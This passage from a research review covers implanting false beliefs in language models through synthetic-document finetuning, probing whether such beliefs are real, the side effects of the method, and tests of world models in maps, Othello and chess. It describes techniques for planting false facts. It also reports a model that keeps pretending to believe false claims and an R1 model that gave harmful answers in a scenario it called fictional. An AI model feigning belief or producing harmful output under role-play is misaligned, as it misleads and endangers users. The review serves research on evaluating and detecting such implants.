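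Wang and colleagues hoped that a truth probe would be less sensitive to context. They fitted a difference-of-means direction to 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations, then tested it on statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, where it averaged 0.95 accuracy. The probe mostly classified the false versions of the inserted claims as true and the true versions as false. But each probe measurement is also taken in a single context, so it cannot show which of Haiku's two answers about gravity was its real belief.

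### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. They define belief depth as how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. It has three parts:

- generality, or whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning only distantly related to it;
- robustness, or whether the fact survives the model's own scrutiny and direct challenges;
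- internal representation, or whether the activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were about false but conceivable events from before the training data ended. The claims also included technical errors that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and plain falsehoods such as the inverse cube law.

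The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. AlphaEdit alters selected weights to replace one association with another. It accepts only single sentences, so the researchers split each universe context into separate claims. For SDF, they mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these steps, the finetuned model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

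To test whether the implanted claims affected related tasks, the researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few assumptions) of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. That budget depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run. Prompted and finetuned models both used the implanted claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were plainly false. The gravity model even revised its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the claims.

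How widely the models applied a false claim depended on how varied the documents were. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct instructions, the models did about as well on direct questions and much worse on distantly related ones. Direct questions therefore can't establish whether a model has merely memorised a claim or has connected it to the rest of what it knows.

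Claims implanted by SDF held up better in the robustness tests than claims implanted by prompting. In one test, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it was asked to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted claim, and in a third, a Claude model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while finetuned models mostly kept defending it, and some tried to persuade their opponent that it was true. Plainly false claims were again the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

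Extra reasoning made almost no difference to whether a model stuck to implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and allowed it up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F. However, the model rarely reversed any conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, true or false, so this result is weaker evidence of conviction than it appears.

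### What the probes could still detect

To test the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues fitted a truth probe to 200 general-knowledge questions and their answers. With both SDF and prompting, the probe rated the implanted version of most claims as true and the real version as false. But the prompted models had abandoned these claims under pressure. A probe can therefore rate a claim as true even when the model's belief in it is very shallow, at least when the prompt itself states the claim.

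In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60, they fitted a linear probe to the other 59 and used it to predict whether that one was true. A probe that only detected the use of synthetic documents would have failed, because half the implanted claims were true. The probes still picked out most of the false claims, but they could not distinguish false events from genuine knowledge when the events were set after the end of the training data, or in three of the five cases set before it.

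A probe's ability to detect false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into recognisable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal the content was. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have picked out the false claims by the astonished tone of the documents they came from, rather than by whether the model believed them. Model A's corpus states the miasma theory as soberly as anything else, so a probe couldn't rely on tone there.

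The best predictor of whether a model adopted a false claim was the normalised probability that the original model gave to the false answer, which explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor. Models typically adopted a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, though plain falsehoods needed more. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Consistency with the universe context and clear statements of the claim mattered far more than realism.

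### Believing and pretending

The finetuned models might still only be pretending to believe the false claims. An independent replication on an AI safety forum tested whether Wang and colleagues' measures could detect such pretence. Its author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling, and got scores close to theirs for plain falsehoods. The author then told the model without this finetuning to pretend to believe the same claim. It scored 100 per cent on all four tests, higher than the finetuned model. Its scores stayed at or near 100 per cent when the prompt also stated the truth or warned the model that it had learned something false.

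The tests thus give a perfect score to a model that nobody would say believes the claim. This doesn't show that finetuned models pretend, since nobody instructed them to, but it weakens the argument that they must believe a claim because they keep asserting it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models gave way when challenged, but those prompts were written to persuade the models. A model instructed to pretend keeps pretending when challenged, so a model that holds firm is doing more than agreeing superficially but could still be playing a role.

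The same author tried to rule out role-play by choosing a claim that would be dangerous to act on, namely that bleach makes a good sports drink. A model that was only pretending to believe this might stop pretending if a user was about to drink bleach. The experiment was inconclusive because the finetuned model had apparently not learned the claim well. DeepSeek's R1 gave harmful answers in a scenario that it described as fictional in its reasoning, so a model may keep role-playing even when its answers are dangerous.

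*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a tagged part of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. The central difficulty was distinguishing belief from instruction-following. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model had not trained on, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

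Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model directly for using the fact without citing the prompt, and the belief rate rose again. They warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust. A model trained to stop saying "the provided facts state" may have changed only what it says, and one can't tell from the belief rate whether anything else changed.

The researchers wanted evidence that they had not trained against, so they used a Jacobian lens, a linear map that translates an activation from the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's results. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact. An ordinary SDF model showed the same pattern for false facts other than the one in its own training documents. The model that took its facts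 from the prompt showed almost none of this pattern for any false fact in the tag.

This is good evidence that the model did not internally mark the fact as false. But when a question presupposed the true fact or a user pushed back, the model gave up its claims more readily than ordinary SDF models did, so the lack of a falsehood signal did not make the belief robust. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which is whether a model can learn through training to distinguish its implanted beliefs from its genuine ones.

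### What happens to the neighbouring beliefs

A model that really comes to believe a claim should also change its related beliefs, but not its unrelated ones. A second forum replication tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three of Wang and colleagues' plain falsehoods. For each claim, the author wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, 20 denials of those statements and 20 unrelated controls, and scored them all from 0 to 1 with a truth probe. For the claim that a new dwarf planet had been discovered, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the average change in score after finetuning.

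| Implanted claim | 3B, claim itself | 3B, related | 3B, denials | 8B, claim itself | 8B, related | 8B, denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking advice | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, scores for related statements rose for all three claims, but scores for the unrelated controls moved too, so some of the apparent inference may be imprecision. In the larger model, the controls mostly held steady, and only the claim about mathematics clearly affected scores for related statements. By Slocum and colleagues' criterion of generality, a model that accepts the baking advice but none of its consequences has a shallow belief. But a new dwarf planet is a weak reason to expect a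 new curriculum, so a small shift there may be the right response.

The dwarf planet claim also shows a problem with the probe. The smaller model gave this false claim a score of 0.94 before any finetuning. The claim is plausible and the model had probably never seen it denied, so the probe seems to have measured something closer to plausibility than belief. Because the score had so little room to rise, a change of 0.05 is almost no evidence of the documents' effect.

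Finetuning on false claims also narrowed the gap between the probe's average scores for unrelated true and false statements. In the larger model, the score for simple true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while the score for false ones stayed below 0.05. In the smaller model, the score for true statements hardly changed, while the score for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. Refitting the probe did not remove the effect. Finetuning on two neutral sets of conversations did not change the larger model's gap, but finetuning on worked mathematics problems narrowed it from 0.88 to 0.75, about as much as the baking documents did. Unfamiliar text may be enough to cause this narrowing, whether or not it is false.

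### When invented companies become real

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* found a larger side effect of the same kind. The researchers trained models on documents that described an AI system with a peculiar habit, such as bringing up animal welfare, and that mentioned invented companies and products. They then asked the models whether entities that never appeared in the documents were real. A typical prompt was "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the score was the normalised probability of "real".

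Training on the documents made Qwen3-14B much more likely to call made-up things real. The figure for the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and the figure for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55. The average gap between real and made-up entities fell from 87.4 points to 31.4. The researchers call this reality drift. They had applied SDF to a post-trained model, as most researchers do, and suspected that SDF was disrupting what the model had learned in post-training.

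Their remedy, which they call grafting, uses simple arithmetic on the weights. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ those of the post-trained one. They train the base model on the synthetic documents, record how much each weight changes, $\Delta$, and add these changes to the post-trained model:

$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

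The right-hand side describes a base model that learns from the documents and then goes through post-training. Suppose post-training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and training the base model on the documents lowers the same weight from 0.50 to 0.47. Then $\Delta$ is −0.03 and the grafted weight is 0.55. If developers had post-trained the altered model instead, the weight would have started at 0.47, and post-training might not have added exactly 0.08. Grafting assumes that it would have added about that much.

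With grafting, the gap on Qwen3-14B was 69.7 points instead of 31.4. The grafted models gave the invented entities from the documents a score of 98.1, compared with 95.1 after direct training, so grafting was not simply a weaker treatment. However, they showed the trained habit somewhat less, and the grafted Llama-3.3-70B showed it much less. An experiment with successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 supports the researchers' explanation. Updates learned before post-training preserved nearly all of the gap in the final instruction-following model, while those learned at any later stage reduced it by 23 to 30 points.

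Implanting a false fact does not always lower the gap as far as 31.4. When the researchers trained directly on documents about five ordinary false claims, the gap fell only from 87.3 to 67.4. Grafting left it at 80.5, although it also installed the claims less strongly (81.8 against 92.8). Weaker belief does not explain this advantage, because an earlier checkpoint from direct training, with belief about as strong as the graft's, had a gap of 60.3. Sutradhar and Roger also found the loss in Qwen3-8B models trained on a single fact each. Their model trained on thousands of facts, with true facts and ordinary instructions mixed in, kept most of the distinction.

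### Two measures, two accounts of the damage

In the grafting study, truth probes also showed more damage from direct training, but in a different place than completions did. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-14B. For completions, the score for real entities is the score for made-up entities plus the reported gap, and the limits for the original model are based only on the gap.

| | Completions, real | Completions, made-up | Probe, real | Probe, made-up |
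|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | at least 87 | at most 13 | 76 | 45 |
| Direct SDF | 90 | 59 | 60 | 50 |
| Grafting | 93 | 23 | 67 | 48 |

The probes suggest that the model had become worse at recognising real entities, while invented ones gained only five points. The completions alone would suggest that it had become credulous, because in them it still recognised real entities and had started to accept invented ones.

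Part of the disagreement may come from the scales. Suppose training makes the model more inclined to answer "real" in general, multiplying the odds of that answer by 20. The probability of "real" would rise from 5 to 51 per cent for an invented entity, but only from 95 to 99.7 per cent for a real one. Nearly all the change in the completions would then be for invented entities, even though the inclination was the same for both. Asking "Is Tavoxidine made up?" with "yes" and "no" as completions would help separate this inclination from a change of belief.

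A probe from the original model can also mislead if finetuning slightly rotates the truth direction, because it then measures along the wrong line and its scores for both groups move towards the middle. The table shows roughly this pattern. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's gap between real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 points to 11.1, but its AUROC for separating them fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so it still ranked them almost as well as before. In Qwen3-14B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, so the ranking got worse too.

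Neither explanation accounts for every result. In the forum replication, refitting the probe did not restore the gap between true and false statements. The gap had narrowed because true statements scored lower in the larger model and false statements scored higher in the smaller one. So we can't assume that a model will always seem to believe the false documents when judged by its completions and to doubt them when judged by a probe.

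A change in the score of an implanted claim means little without the changes in comparable claims. Direct training raised the score of the invented entities in the documents from 25.1 to 95.1, but it also raised the score of invented entities that the documents never mentioned by at least 46 points, so a good part of the increase was probably not specific to what the documents said. With grafting, the score of the unmentioned entities stayed at 23.2, and much more of the increase was specific to the documents' content.

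The blurring also makes calibration against anchor statements less reliable. A 3-point error in a disputed claim's score shifts its calibrated score by 0.1 when the true and false anchors are 30 points apart, but by 0.3 when they are 9.7 points apart. Researchers should therefore report each model's scores for the true and false anchors separately, and the difference between them.

### A small corpus added late

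Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents total about 20 million tokens, while talkie's corpus of old text has 260 billion, or 13,000 times as many. Nearly every synthetic document supports the claim, and none disputes it. A real corpus mentions malaria only now and then, and it includes occasional dissenters such as Lancisi, who blamed mosquitoes.

The small corpus is still a fair substitute in some respects. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about true recent events as well as, and sometimes better than, real pretraining documents. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on five false facts left a bias towards the implanted subject in the models' activations. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced this bias, but also affected how far the models accepted the false facts.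 The marker that Slocum and colleagues put on their documents has a similar trade-off. In the grafting experiments, it cut the score of made-up entities after direct training from 58.8 to 27.7, but weakened the trained habit by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also provides the most direct comparison. The researchers mixed the animal-welfare documents with ordinary web text, trained the Qwen3-14B base model on the mixture, and then post-trained it. They trained a control model the same way without the synthetic documents, then applied direct SDF to one copy of it and grafting to another. The documents' invented entities scored 94 or 95 in all three altered models, compared with 53 in the control. Unrelated made-up entities gained only 5 points over the control when the documents were included in the earlier training. Direct SDF raised their score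 to 61 per cent and grafting to 50, which implies gains of roughly 30 and 20 points.

The habit itself was weaker when the documents came before post-training. It scored 46 out of 100, compared with 66 for direct SDF, 72 for grafting and 29 for the control. Late training reproduced the specific belief well, but it exaggerated the belief's influence on behaviour and made the model more credulous, which earlier training hardly did. The post-training used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, and longer post-training might widen the difference.

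SDF is therefore better for testing measures than for predicting what a whole corpus does to a model. Twin models trained from scratch have no earlier post-training for the corpus to disturb, so model A should not show this kind of reality drift. But there is no unaltered copy of A, so nobody could check how far its scores had shifted for reasons unrelated to malaria.

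## Do different records of the same world produce the same world model?

With synthetic documents, a researcher knows one false claim in the corpus but has no complete list of what the model ought to believe. Games and street maps are small enough to have such a list. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in every position, so when two models disagree about whether a move is legal, a program can check which is right. For malaria, a researcher can compare model A with model B and with current medicine, but not with a complete set of facts.

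Games and maps also make it easy to produce different records of one world. Experts' games and games of random legal moves follow the same rules, but random play reaches many positions that experts avoid. If training recovers the rules behind a corpus, models trained on either record should learn the same world model, meaning internal structure that tracks the state of the board.

### Why a legal next move proves little

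The simplest test is whether a model's most probable move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to show that a model can pass this test without any information about the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column has space left. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

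A better test has to check more than the next move. Vafa and colleagues treat a game or a city as a finite set of states, with fixed rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, implies that any two different states in the most compact such description have a distinguishing sequence, a sequence of moves that is possible from one state but not from the other. That sequence can be long. Two of their Connect-4 boards allow the same next moves, and the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves.

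For example, suppose a street grid has two rows and four columns of intersections, and every route starts in the north-west corner. The routes "east, south" and "south, east" end at the same intersection, so a model that has learned the grid should accept the same continuations after both. Sequence compression measures whether it does. The routes "east" and "east, east" end at neighbouring intersections on the northern street. A driver can go east, west or south next from either one, so a test of single turns can't distinguish them. But the driver can go east twice more only after the first route. Sequence distinction measures whether the model accepts "east, east" after the first route and rejects it after the second.

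For any two routes, let $D_W$ be all the continuations that are possible after the first but not after the second. Let $B_W$ contain only those that become impossible at their very last move, as "east, east" does. $D_m$ and $B_m$ are the same sets according to the model. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model detects, and precision is the share of the differences it detects that are real. Compression has only a precision score, because it compares routes that end in the same state and so have no real difference to detect. A pair of routes scores 1 if the model treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues couldn't check every continuation, so they sampled 30 per pair, and they counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1 per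 cent.

### Three records of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate three corpora of routes. The first contained only shortest paths. The second contained shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. Each route gave the origin, the destination and then a series of compass directions, so the models never saw the map.

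All three models seemed to have learned the city. They produced valid routes between new pairs of origins and destinations 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The table includes the other tests. For the detour rows, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and counted how many routes remained valid to the end.

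| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
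| Valid routes with 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The three models look similar in the first two rows, but the other rows show that only the random-walk model could reliably distinguish different states. Even that model failed to recognise half of the pairs of routes that ended in the same state. It would have scored 1.00 on compression if the researchers had checked only the next turn.

Routes in the shortest-path corpus average about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of routes should have no detours. That is close to the 69 per cent that stayed valid, so a single detour was probably enough to make a route invalid in most cases.

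Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added an invented street only when a route made no sense without one. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether the model might have a correct map and just make occasional mistakes, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes alone did not explain the model's map.

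The three corpora differed in size as well as in the kind of route, and the models differed in size too. The random-walk corpus had 4.7 billion tokens and its model had 1.5 billion parameters, while the shortest-path corpus had 120 million tokens and its model had 89 million parameters. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gap between these two models. The noisy-path model also had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, but it did no better on compression and only slightly better on distinction.

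A more serious concern is that the routes leading to each state in the test were random walks, and only one of the models had trained on random walks. The researchers reduced this advantage by using only routes in which the model had given every turn a probability above 1 per cent.

### Expert and random Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game in *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network that sees only lists of moves develops a representation of the board. They trained one model on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. When each model was tested on new games of the kind it was trained on, the championship model's top predicted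 move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the random-game model.

The researchers fitted probes that classified each square as empty, black or white. When the probe was a small neural network, its error at the best layer was 9.4 per cent for the championship model, 1.7 per cent for the random-game model and 25.4 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes had an error of at least 20 per cent in every model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour, and the error of linear probes fell below 10 per cent. A probe can therefore perform poorly because the researcher's labels don't match the way the network represents the world.

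To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's reading changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach. Interventions also showed that the random-game model's top move depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship model's depended on many other squares too, as a strategic choice would.

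By these measures, both models represent the board, one more accurately than the other. But when Vafa and colleagues ran the sequence tests on the same two models, the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When they replaced 10 per cent of each model's moves, the championship model completed 5 per cent of games legally and the random-game model 97 per cent. As in Manhattan, the positions in the compression test came from random games, and championship players would never reach many of them.

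The random corpus was also more than a hundred times as large as the championship corpus. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on different numbers of games from the same two collections. With 20,000 games each, the models trained from scratch made illegal moves 5 to 18 per cent of the time after training on championship games and 24 to 38 per cent after training on random games. With the full collections, the error rate was 3.6 to 5.7 per cent for championship games and below 0.1 per cent for random games.

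With equal numbers of games, the expert record looks better. But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games of its own kind, and experts' moves are easier to predict because experts play a narrower range of them. A model can make legal moves most of the time by repeating common ones. When the models trained on the full collections had to produce two moves in a row, the error rose to between 22 and 28 per cent for championship games and between 3 and 6 per cent for random ones. Vafa and colleagues did not run the sequence tests on equally large corpora, so their Othello result doesn't separate the effect of the kind of game from the effect of the number of games.

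### Chess complicates the result

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) compared six chess corpora by training models with the same architecture and 86 million parameters for three passes over the data. The games came from strong human players, from the chess engine Stockfish playing against engines of varying strength, from Lichess, a public site where most players are amateurs, and from random legal play.

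Each model played black in 1,000 games that began with openings from its own corpus. White played either random legal moves or legal moves chosen to make the model give illegal replies a high probability. A model failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

| Corpus | Games | Legal moves in test games | Failed against random moves | Failed against adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
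| Strong players | 0.5 million | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| Random | 0.5 million | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| Random | 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| Engine | 8 million | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| Random | 10 million | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| Lichess | 16 million | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the models had fully learned the rules, even those whose moves in ordinary test games were legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The models trained on random games did worse than those trained on purposeful play, the opposite of the result in Manhattan and Othello.

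Game length explains part of this gap. Against random moves, games lasted about 50 moves after the opening for the Lichess model and 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games, presumably because the Lichess model could checkmate a weak opponent. The Lichess model therefore failed about twice per 1,000 moves and the random-game model about six times, a threefold gap instead of a sixfold one. About half of the random-game model's failures against an earlier version of the adversary also came from falsely declaring that the game was over.

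The familiar openings also helped the Lichess model. When Balogh and Jelasity started its games with random moves, its failure rate against that earlier adversary rose from about 39 per cent to 67 per cent after 20 random moves and to 86 per cent after 60. The model trained on 10 million random games failed more often, at 97 per cent, even from its usual openings.

The disagreement with Vafa and colleagues comes mainly from what each test measures. Balogh and Jelasity test soundness, meaning that a model never makes an illegal move. The sequence tests also penalise a model for rejecting legal moves, so a model that plays only a few of the legal moves can be sound and still fail them. When Balogh and Jelasity compared the legal moves in each position with the moves to which a model gave at least 1 per cent probability, the models trained on random games matched the rules better than those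 trained on purposeful play. The models trained on purposeful play were less likely to make illegal moves in their usual style of play, but they captured less of what the rules allow.

### What a purposeful record leaves out

In championship games, a move may never appear because it is illegal or because it is legal but bad. A model that predicts the next move should give it almost no probability in either case, so training on these games does little to teach the model the difference. In random play, every legal move eventually appears, so a move that never appears in a common situation is probably illegal. A corpus of shortest paths has the same limitation as championship games, because it never shows a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

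Balogh and Jelasity tested this explanation by training some models to spread their probability over all the legal moves, rather than to predict only the move that a player made. This supplied the information that purposeful play leaves out, and the moves the models accepted then matched the legal ones better. The models were still not sound, and the Lichess model trained this way failed against the adversary in 95 per cent of games. Many of these models broke down once a game went past 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, which would be strange if they were simply deriving the moves from a representation of the board.

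When players have goals, the earlier moves can also help predict the next one, even if the board is known. Two championship openings may lead to the same board but suggest players of different styles, and a good predictor of championship games should then expect different next moves. The compression test can count this as a failure. In random play, the earlier moves give no information about the next one beyond what is on the board, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. The detour results are therefore better evidence against the championship model than the compression results, because the detour test requires only legal moves.

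Model A's medical texts are a purposeful record too. If physicians always advised armies to build on high ground away from swamps, A's corpus may contain few reports of soldiers who slept on a dry hill beside open barrels of water, where mosquitoes can breed. A could then give good advice about ordinary sites but poor advice about the hill with the barrels, much as the route models failed after a detour. A researcher testing what A has learned about the disease should include such unusual cases and also ask B about them, since any model may be less reliable on them.

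A program that generates random games already contains all the rules, so its corpus covers them more completely as it grows. Medicine has no equivalent of random play, because nobody could generate random true reports about malaria without already knowing how the disease works.

### Why probes and sequence tests disagree

A probe read the intersection correctly from the shortest-path model 91 per cent of the time, but the model scored 0.10 on compression. For the championship Othello model, a probe classified more than 90 per cent of squares correctly, but the compression score was zero. The results differ partly because the two tests count errors differently. A probe's score includes every square or turn it reads correctly, while a pair of routes can fail the compression test because of a single continuation out of 30. The probes were also fitted and tested on the kind of data each model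 was trained on, whereas the sequence tests went beyond it.

A further reason is that a model may not use what a probe finds. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess models both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe. On the Lichess model, this probe read almost every square correctly, but the adversary still succeeded in 41.7 per cent of games, compared with 48.1 per cent without the extra training. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the rate did not fall at all. In another experiment, the adversary chose moves to make the probe misread the board. When the ordinary Lichess model then made an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 19 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too, so a model using that board could have avoided it.

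This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' interventions, which changed the Othello model's moves by changing the board state that a probe decoded. But Li and colleagues altered activations from the middle layers onwards, while Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board only from the last layer and did not intervene on it. By the last layer, the move may already be determined, and information about the board could remain there without affecting it. Balogh and Jelasity's results are good evidence that the last-layer probe doesn't show what drives the model's moves, and weaker evidence that the model never uses a board.

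Comparing two models' activations directly has a similar weakness. Yuan and Søgaard fitted linear maps between Othello models with different architectures and found that the translated activations were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction). They concluded that the models had learned the same board. But these models were trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still made illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time. Models could evidently have similar activations even when they had learned the rules poorly. Yuan and Søgaard also compared only models trained on the same corpus, so their results don't show whether championship and random games lead to the same representation.

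Behavioural tests are practical for comparing corpora because they need no common coordinates. For this reason, *Tracking World States with Language Models* compares the legal moves available from predicted and actual chess positions. The sequence tests can also be applied to text if the world it describes is simple enough. Vafa and colleagues gave language models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when given complete clues. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged a further clue differently after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible.

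### What a model assumes when it learns something new

How a model generalises from a few examples can also reveal its world model. Someone who knows Othello and learns that a position counts as "red" will assume that it is still red when reached by a different order of moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test of inductive bias, the kinds of pattern that a learner favours when the data leave several possible.

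The researchers assign 0 or 1 at random to every state of a known world and fine-tune the model on a small number of labelled sequences. They then look at its predictions for other sequences and repeat the procedure with new random labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's prediction, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right)$$

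$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right)$$

The first score is high if the model gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state. The second is high if the model doesn't give the same label to sequences that lead to different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always answers 1 gets a perfect first score. No particular label is correct in advance, so the test measures only which sequences the model groups together.

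Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. When a network was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, it recovered the correct law every time.

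In Othello, on scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the model more inclined to rely on the board when learning new tasks. Further tests suggested that the models grouped boards by which next moves were legal. Models fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong one that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one.

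This result is much less favourable than the earlier random-game model's compression score of 0.98. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the later ones made legal moves only about 90 per cent of the time. The tests also measure different things. A network can keep track of the whole board when it predicts moves and still rely on something simpler when fine-tuned on a new task.

Vafa and colleagues used this test to compare architectures, not corpora, but it would suit models A and B well. A researcher could invent a category of disease, label malaria and yellow fever as members and a broken leg as a non-member, and see which other diseases each model adds. If A added cholera, which many nineteenth-century physicians also blamed on bad air, and B added dengue, which mosquitoes also carry, the two models would be grouping diseases by different causes.

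## Can a model's causal beliefs be extracted and compared?

If model A groups malaria with cholera and model B groups it with dengue, they probably disagree about its cause, but the grouping alone doesn't show which causes each model accepts. Both corpora contain reports that fever is common near marshes. This is an association, meaning that a village near a marsh is more likely to have fever. A causal claim also implies what would happen if someone intervened, for example by draining the marsh.

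A causal graph shows such claims as arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. Suppose the two models have these graphs:

- Model A: marsh → foul air, marsh → mosquitoes, foul air → fever.
- Model B: marsh → foul air, marsh → mosquitoes, mosquitoes → fever.

In an invented county, half the villages have a marsh, foul air and mosquitoes, and 30 per cent of their people catch fever each summer. In the other villages, which have none of the three, 2 per cent do. Both graphs fit these figures but imply different effects of intervening.

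| Question | Model A | Model B |
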